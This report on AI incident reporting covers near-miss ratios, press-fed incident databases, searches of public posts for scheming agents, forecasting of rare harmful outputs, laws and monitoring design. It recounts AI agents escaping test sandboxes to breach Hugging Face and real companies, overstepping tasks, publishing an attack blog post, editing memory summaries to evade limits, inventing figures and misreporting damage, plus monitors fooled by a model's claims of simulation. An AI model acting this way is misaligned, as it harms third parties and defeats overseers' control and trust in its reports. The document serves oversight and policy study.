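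Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, recommend recording near misses as well as harms, because near misses are much more common. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. At 300 to 1, a fault that causes one serious harm a year causes a near miss every 1.2 days. It would take about a year to appear in a record limited to harm, but could appear within a week in one that included near misses. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and people have less reason to report something that ended well, so the gain in lead time would be smaller.

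### Who reports, and to whom

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and dams. They identified seven choices facing anyone who sets up such a system for AI.

| Choice | Options | Experience elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning; holding someone responsible | Few systems do both, because the prospect of a fine deters reports |
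| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties; regulators or other bodies | Each party sees only some failures, so several channels find more |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Details of a security flaw can help attackers |
| Stage of the danger | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Mandates mostly cover severe harm |
| Compulsion | Mandatory or voluntary | By one estimate, manufacturers under a mandate file 90% of reports in the main US database on medical products |
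| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Anonymity helps individuals who fear reprisals |
| Follow-up | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates |

Aviation is the usual model for voluntary reporting. Its confidential system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit much of that to its design. NASA runs the system and has no power over airlines, reports carry no names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. When the railways copied the arrangement, also under NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI may turn out more like the railways, because its developers compete hard and guard technical details, the AI industry has almost no unions, and AI failures are spread across every industry that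 uses it.

Some evidence supports making reporting mandatory. After US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. But companies can avoid reporting when the requirement is vague. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report cases in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim also describe how, when the US road safety regulator asked carmakers for documents on safety defects, they denied that there were defects or that the problems concerned safety. One of them later recalled cars for the fault in question.

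Mandatory reporting works best when it is triggered by an outcome that outsiders can verify, such as a death or a deleted database. That leaves out near misses, so a voluntary channel run by someone other than the regulator has to collect them.

### Classifying by cause and severity

To give early warning, incident records have to separate faults of the system from faults of its users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies each by where the harm first arose: in the system's own output or behaviour, in the way people used or interacted with it, or in wider society, such as the labour market. It also records whether someone used the system against its provider's stated purpose. In September 2026 the newest entry on the home page of the AI Incident Database concerned a former police officer in California who reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers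 to track a woman he was seeing and her partners. The cameras worked as designed, and the study's rules would class the case as misuse. It belongs in any count of harm from AI, but it is not evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to control.

News stories usually lack the detail needed to find the cause of a failure. The model report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) covers the model and its version, its intended and actual use, how autonomously it was working, which tools it could reach, the safeguards in place, and any other systems that contributed. The version matters most for tracking trends, because without it nobody can tell whether a fault has gone away or moved to a new release.

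### Two databases fed by the press

The AI Incident Database relies on members of the public to submit cases, which editors then check. The OECD's monitor gathers news automatically, and AI writes at least some of its summaries.

The newest incident on the AI Incident Database's home page in September 2026 was number 1697. According to Atherton (2025), who compiles the database's roundups, numbers 1153 to 1253 cover August to October 2025, or about 34 a month. Reaching 1697 by September 2026 implies about 42 a month since then, a rise of roughly a quarter. Atherton notes that some incidents came to light long after they happened, so these are rates of logging, which could rise if editors added entries faster, even if incidents were no more frequent.

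Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the OECD's monitor had eight and 77. Removing duplicates and stories that only described the problem in general reduced the OECD counts to one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The 12 entries in the AI Incident Database included a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a survey of harmful chatbot characters. With those included, the estimated number of harmful events rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Depending on how a few entries were treated, the estimated growth ranged from threefold to about fifty-thousandfold.

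Relying on the press also biases incident databases. Reporters favour sudden, dramatic events, and the databases mostly include those covered in English. Harm that builds up slowly or happens in private rarely makes the news. If editors' interests change, the amount of AI harm will seem to change too. Databases built from press reports can show that a kind of harm exists and give a lower limit on how much of it there is, but they are a poor source of trends.

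### Searching public posts for misbehaving agents

When a coding agent ignores an instruction, the incident rarely makes the news, but the user may well complain online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, used such complaints to look for agents that pursue aims their users did not intend, especially agents that do so covertly.

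The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or for surprise, and contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the posts and screenshots and scored the evidence out of 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. Many described the same event, so software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days. After the researchers reviewed 14 widely shared cases by hand, 698 incidents remained.

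Most of the incidents were mild or thinly documented. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, a level that allows for partial evidence or minor misbehaviour, and only one incident scored 8. In that case, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used open-source library, rejected a change proposed by an agent, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not called for an attack.

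Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI therefore explains only part of the increase. The comparison can't rule out that incidents rose because people used agents much more, since post counts measure conversation and nobody had a figure for use.

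The centre now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the observatory counted 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far. The count nearly doubled from June to July, as headlines reported, but the July figure is slightly below the 319 of February and March, so unless the method changed in between, July looks more like a return to earlier levels than a new high. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) adds that software developers posted most of the cases, and that the observatory believes it misses many. In one case outside software development, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place.

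The OECD's monitor then recorded the press coverage as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which covers more than 300 events.

### Open models and agents

Developers can monitor models that run on their own servers. But when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot see how those copies are used. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, give this blind spot as a reason to collect reports from others besides the developer. Their October memo responds to New York's new law on frontier models, which covers systems based on how much money and computing power went into training them. They think an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it works.

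The memo's evidence includes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that openly available models running on local machines could drive a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Tech Policy Press reports a milder case, in which the open model Kimi K3 got out of its test environment but didn't enter anyone else's systems. Neither was a failure in ordinary use, and the memo's case depends more on who could see such a failure than on how many have occurred.

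They want reports from the whole chain of companies between the developer and the user, since the business that runs an open model has logs its developer lacks. Wei and Heim describe a precedent in pesticide monitoring, where farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and several government departments all contribute reports because none of them sees all of the harm. Collecting reports from more sources brings more duplicates and noise, and small businesses may not know that an agent has failed. Matias and Zhang accept that filing a report has to become less burdensome. They also warn that AI investigators lack agreed standards, and that training by reward gives models an incentive to mislead the people who test them. If that is right, an agent's own account of an incident deserves little weight, whoever files it.

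### Dividing by use

Reports depend on three quantities:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone reports

Suppose reports of failures rise from 100 to 300 in a year while use grows fivefold. If people report the same share of failures as before, the failure rate has fallen by 40% (3 / 5 = 0.6). If they became half as likely to report, perhaps because they were used to the problem, the rate has risen by 20% (3 / (5 × 0.5) = 1.2). If a scandal made them twice as likely to report, it has fallen by 70%. Anyone who quotes the 40% fall is assuming that reporting habits didn't change. Whatever happened to the rate, three times as many people reported a failure, and a hospital that has to treat them will plan by that total.

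For self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated both the number of relevant conversations and the share with undesirable responses. OpenAI had published that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers scaled this up to all chatbots and estimated roughly 4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's own tests, they inferred that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% in the last three months of the year. That makes 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold while the total tripled, so the rate of harm per conversation fell by about 44%.

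They call this pattern "mitigating". In the "escalating" pattern, the rate of harm rises too. Two other labels cover cases where fewer people are exposed. After allowing for rough margins of error, they gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating", and 32% to the possibility that the data are inconclusive.

The estimate is only as reliable as OpenAI's tests. It calculates harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so the fall in the rate is the improvement OpenAI reported, applied to every other chatbot. The tests used difficult conversations, which probably makes the 4 million too high. Averages may also hide a worse trend among teenagers or on AI companion apps. A denominator is still useful, but for general AI it will usually come from the company whose product is being assessed. Deliberate attacks have almost no denominator, since attackers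 don't announce their attempts and failed ones go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Driving

Automated driving has the most mature record of failures in a narrow system, covering both the number of failures and the amount of use. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and the cars record their mileage. Mengesha and colleagues place crash filings in their strongest tier of evidence.

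Operators can use such data to catch frequent faults quickly. A hypothetical fleet that drives a million miles a week and has two injury crashes per million miles would have about eight in four weeks. If a software update doubled the rate, the operator would see about 16, and the chance of seeing 16 or more if the rate hadn't changed is under 1%. Deaths are too rare to reveal a change this quickly. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have a death about every two years. An update that doubled that rate could go unnoticed for a long time, unless minor crashes rose along with it.

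Crash reporting for self-driving cars offers three lessons for general AI systems. An outcome, such as a crash, should trigger the duty to report, regardless of fault. Regulators should require operators to report miles driven as well as crashes, since outsiders often have to rely on the operators' own publications for mileage. Crash rates should also be compared with those of human drivers in similar conditions, because a fleet that keeps to dry city streets should have fewer crashes per mile than drivers who go everywhere.

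Use is harder to measure for AI agents than for cars. One mile of driving is roughly like another, but an agent may summarise a thousand emails and then alter a company's accounts, and those are not 1,001 equal tasks. It would help to count separately the actions that an agent can't undo. Failures are also harder to detect. A car crash leaves wreckage and witnesses, while an agent's mistake may sit in a file for months. An agent may also give a false account of its own failure, as a coding assistant did in 2025 when it misreported the damage after deleting a live database.

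### What a clean test leaves open

Before release there are no incidents to count, only tests. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^10,000. The largest p that still gives the result a 5% chance is close to

p = 3 / 10,000

and the same calculation gives 3/n for any large number of tests n, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. A clean result on 10,000 tests is therefore compatible with 3 failures in every 10,000 uses. At 10 million uses a day, that is 3,000 failures a day. The true number may well be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show it. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need a clean run of 30 million tests, all of them typical of real use.

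The rule also applies to the search of posts on X. To check the model's scores, two people rated 52 posts, and the model agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But even if the model had made no errors on those 52 posts, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%. If it wrongly accepted just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, those errors would make up about 365 of the 895 it accepted. The researchers read the highest-scoring cases themselves, so the doubt is mainly about the many that scored 5.

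### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Each answer is either harmful or not, so testers learn little from a run of harmless ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test question by estimating the probability that the model answers it harmfully, for example by asking the same question many times. A question that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but it is much more dangerous than one the model refuses every time.

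They then look only at the worst questions. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer to the worst question in n. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests, and their data roughly confirm, that

log(1 / Q(n)) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten worst questions in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks the left-hand side by the same proportion. As an illustration, suppose that the worst question in 100 draws a harmful answer once in a million tries and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. In powers of ten, that is a drop from 6 to 4, or by a third. Another third takes it to 2.7, so the worst question in 10,000 should succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who asked each of 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

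Jones and colleagues, most of them at the developer Anthropic, tested this by generating 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 questions, forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with what the model did. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions.

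The researchers also tested the method on misaligned behaviour. They gave a model thousands of job descriptions and had it choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter, where no job description in the small test made the bad choice more likely than the other, they were off by 0.14, only a little better than the simpler method's 0.18.

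A factor of ten is a wide margin, but this method gives an estimate, whereas the rule of three gives only an upper limit. The test questions have to resemble the real ones, and attackers adapt theirs to the model. The longest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many questions as the test, while popular models answer billions. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep running the calculation on real traffic after release, which would partly address the mismatch between test and real questions. The method also needs many answers, since 100 for each of 10,000 questions makes a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to find each question's probability with fewer answers. Researchers steer a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, then correct for how much less likely the original was to give each of those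 answers.

### Which faults of narrow systems foreshadow those of agents

We should expect general agents to have some of the faults already seen in narrow systems. A driving system can fail on a kind of road it never met in training, and an agent can fail in an office unlike its training environment. A bad update gives every car in a fleet the same fault at once, and would do the same to every copy of an agent, so the failures happen together and can't be treated as independent. Drivers who supervise a reliable system stop paying attention, as do people who approve an agent's actions all day. A system that maximises a score will exploit any gap between the score and its purpose, as an agent in a boat-racing game did when it circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Years of data from cars and scanners are a fair guide to which of these failures to expect in agents, but not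 to how often they will occur.

Other faults have no precursor in narrow systems because they depend on abilities those systems lack. An AI that only reads medical scans can't recognize when it is being tested, persuade a user, enlist another program, or look for a way around a rule that blocks its goal. For the same reason, no number of safe miles driven by autonomous cars would justify a regulator's confidence that more capable systems are free of these faults.

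The nearest forerunners of those faults come from weak general agents already in use, like the one that wrote the blog post and the one that cleared the waiting list. Both openly did something their owners had not asked for, and a person noticed and reported it. A count based on users' complaints will miss more failures as agents get better at hiding what they do.

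## Incidents at the frontier developers and the duty to report them

Users can complain only about AI systems they have access to. Frontier developers test models before releasing them and keep some models internal permanently, so outsiders have usually not used the most capable current agents. Most of the worst failures that developers disclosed in 2026 happened while the models were still internal. One involved a research model that Anthropic never planned to release, and no search of public posts could have found that failure.

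### Why these failures happen out of sight

Developers give agents more freedom in tests than in products. To learn what a model can do, they switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the released version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that tests of cyberattack skill favour models that persist and look for ways round obstacles, and that companies run these tests many thousands of times. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours, far longer than most conversations with a chatbot.

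According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been running in the tests where its worst incident began. The agents therefore had the fewest restrictions where nobody was watching them closely.

Failures under such conditions probably make the products people use look more dangerous than they are. Anthropic considers the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But these failures are more useful for early warning than complaints about products, because they show how an agent behaves when a safeguard is missing. Sooner or later a safeguard will be missing in ordinary use too, and by then the agent will be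 more capable.

### The main cases

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well an AI can carry out cyberattacks in a contained setting. The agents escaped their isolated environment and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They obtained credentials there and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

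Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement on 21 July. Its statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Diario TI, the company's August report describes agents of a single research model for internal use only.

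OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. An outside partner had built the tests, and both it and Anthropic wrongly believed that the environment had no connection to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real.

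That search missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

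Milder cases followed. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

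The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has left that incident for a separate assessment. Another case involved Australia's Medicare portal. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of such events between July and October. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied many of them by searching their own records, so the total reflects who searched as much as whose agents misbehaved.

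None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had revealed the risk of the break-ins. Anthropic writes that it had never tried a cyberattack exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within its limits. It has since added one. This is a reason to count incidents during testing as indicators alongside planned tests, because they can expose faults that nobody had thought to test for, as these did.

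### How long it took anyone to notice

Detection delays in these cases varied from minutes to more than half a year.

| Event | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model reaches the internet during training, September | Automatic monitor, during the run | 15 minutes |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's investigation, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion | About 7 to 9 days |
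| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic found it on 28 September | 72 days; police learned after 81 |
| Case of Australia's Medicare portal | Notice to Australia | 84 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins, April | Search of past test runs | Three to four months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in, January | Second search, in August | Six to eight months |

The 15-minute figure comes from OpenAI's own account, as summarised in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Philadelphia dates come from a police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The Hugging Face figure is less certain because it uses a timeline that Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*,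 pieced together from public reports and called a best guess. In that timeline, the attack started on 11 July and OpenAI discovered it between 18 and 20 July. The Australian figure comes from Parnes.

An incident enters the table only once somebody has found it, so a break-in from September that takes seven months to discover will be missing until April 2027. Recent incidents will therefore always seem to have short delays, even if detection is not improving. Anyone tracking detection delay should wait a fixed period, such as a year, before comparing one month's incidents with another's, and should expect to revise the delays for recent months upwards.

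The events also differ in how visible they are. Software can continuously check network logs for connections from a model that should be offline. The Philadelphia agent was allowed to use the web, so its connection was not unusual, and only someone who read what it typed could see that the tip was false. The September figure therefore gives little idea of how fast a monitor would catch an agent that misuses its permitted access.

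Apart from Hugging Face, the victims were bad at detecting the incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. They later called the delay "unacceptable". If victims rarely notice incidents, the developer is often the only one able to discover them, and how long that takes depends on whether it looks.

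### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face activity

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July. Diario TI describes a system of four layers, starting with the checks that need the least compute. Small classifiers scan the model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and OpenAI has tuned them to miss as little as possible, which causes more false alarms. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reviews the whole history. In sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

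The first layer might miss a new kind of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the first did not flag. Misbehaviour that the first layer always misses therefore has a 5% chance of review each time it occurs. The chance that the second layer reviews at least one case is 64% after 20 occurrences (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 95% after 60. Random review is good at finding repeated misbehaviour, provided that the second layer can recognise it, but it would probably miss a single disastrous act.

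To test the enlarged system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that breached Hugging Face. In the replay, an alert reached its security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, which would have left more than 30 hours to shut them down before the breach. During the actual attack in July, OpenAI learned of it about a week after it began, when the breach had already happened.

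OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI built the new monitors after studying this incident, so we should expect them to catch it. The replay doesn't show how often they would catch other kinds of incidents, or how many false alarms they would raise in a normal week.

Anthropic's replays of its incidents had more mixed results. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters that block dangerous autonomous actions in its products would have stopped two of the three main incidents. But a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account can share the agent's mistake, so the network logs in OpenAI's last layer may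 matter more than the first three layers suggest.

The September incident was a harder test than the replay because it was unplanned. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* had reported stricter isolation at OpenAI the month before. A model still got out, but this time the monitors noticed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its frontier models while it strengthened containment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now accepts that isolation alone can't hold highly capable models, and describes teams of its strongest models that continually try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps.

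### What the US government counts as a control incident

On 16 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for handling such events. Their document refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The definitions therefore cover today's agents, and the phrase doesn't imply that the agencies believe superhuman AI has arrived.

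NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers explicit and implicit measures that set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

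The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission causes a control incident even if no computer is compromised.

The 2026 cases show where the definition will cause arguments. Anthropic's test prompts told Claude to break into a target and didn't say which systems were off limits, so the company could claim, and in July more or less did, that the models had done what the exercise asked. But the prompts also said there was no internet access, which implies that no real company was a legitimate target. These break-ins count as control incidents if the definition includes the word "implicit", and leaving it out would let a developer avoid the category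 by writing vague instructions.

The false tip is harder to classify. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Most people would think an agent shouldn't need to be told not to send the police false evidence. A spam filter stopped the tip, and whether the act was still "significant" depends on a severity scale that the agencies have left for future work.

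An agent that an attacker has hijacked counts as instructed, so its actions fall outside the definition. This keeps the count of control incidents from rising just because criminals become more active. It also means that nobody can classify an event before establishing its cause, which can take a long time. Anthropic wrote on 30 July that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a deeper analysis, it called the behaviour misaligned and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. A developer that waited to be sure of the category before reporting would have waited for months, so it is better to report the facts first and correct the explanation later.

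The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit gaps in their security, and to set up channels for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the advice on the later stages. Developers should monitor agents at several levels, from their reasoning to the network, and prevent the agents from interfering with the monitors. After an incident, they should pause similar agents, preserve the model and its logs, and have people verify the key facts, with cross-checks by AI models from a different family. Before restarting, they should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, as OpenAI did.

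The last three practices recommend that developers notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, meet their legal duties to report, and voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. Developers should explain what the agent broke into and why it acted as it did. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, argues that these practices leave victims exposed. They give victims no right to the recommended notice, and a developer that took 81 days to tell them would face no penalty under the document. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. That could give them some force through the courts, but only after someone has been harmed and found out who caused it.

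### What the law requires

Binding duties to report exist in the European Union and California, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
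| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control of it, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
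| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Federal key practices | Control incidents and near misses | None; voluntary | NIST and the NSA |

These laws mostly require developers to report harm that has already happened. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Its clause on models that deceive their developers comes closest to an early-warning indicator, because it doesn't require an injury. But the deception must undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

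California officials said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. This is unsurprising given the wording of the law, since nobody was hurt, nobody has reported losses anywhere near a billion dollars, and Mowshowitz thinks the agents made little effort to hide their tracks from OpenAI. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons with one another.

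So an incident that OpenAI called unprecedented triggered no duty to report in the company's home state. A threshold of death or injury suits a law meant to hold companies responsible for damage, but it is too late to provide early warning. If a stronger agent causes a death, California will receive a report within 15 days, but the law does not require reports of the earlier escapes by weaker agents.

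SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers could mention a near miss in these summaries, but they decide what their assessments cover.

The deadlines are also weak because they start only when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. If the tip had been reportable, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline and missed New York's 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before anyone at the company noticed the tip. Cutting the legal deadline from 15 days to three would save at most 12 days, whereas the searches in the table above took months to begin. A law could reduce the delay more by requiring developers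 to monitor their agents and keep the records, so that they learn of incidents sooner.

Voluntary disclosure has filled part of the gap. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes six more cases that OpenAI published in September, along with a framework for releasing such reports. In one case a model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it could disregard its normal limits, and OpenAI found 27 instances of this. In another, a model used credentials without permission, failed to get the figures it wanted, and invented them. Any employee can now flag a case and ask for its release, though technical staff decide whether to release it. OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were irregular and often late because it waited to combine several cases into one report. It also warns that the six cases don't indicate how often misalignment occurs. For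 example, 27 edited summaries could be a common fault or a very rare one, depending on how many summaries the models wrote.

### GovAI's recommendations and the case against wider reporting

GovAI wants lawmakers to close these gaps in seven ways:

1. Make developers report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.
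4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The best evidence for a duty to report is a case in which one developer's disclosure led another to find its own incidents. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic began its review two days later, and by 24 July it had found three incidents of its own, the earliest of which it had overlooked since April. If someone had told Anthropic in the spring that a test environment could be open to the internet without anyone knowing, it might have checked then. Such a warning needs little detail about how an agent got out, so it gives attackers little help.

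Extending the duty to training, testing and internal use is almost as easy to defend, since that is where these events took place. Tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, so a developer shouldn't have to report a model for attacking a simulated company in a sealed environment. If the model reaches a real company, however, that is an incident. The law could require a report when an agent's actions leave the test environment or interfere with the developer's controls, and, during internal use, when an agent gains access that nobody granted it.

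Rules on preserving data also seem worthwhile. Anthropic found the January break-in in August only because it had kept the transcripts, and a company that deleted its test records after six months might well have missed it. The National Law Review warns that keeping more data can conflict with privacy rules and with a company's existing deletion schedules. That is a real problem for records of customers' conversations but a small one for tests, which involve no customers.

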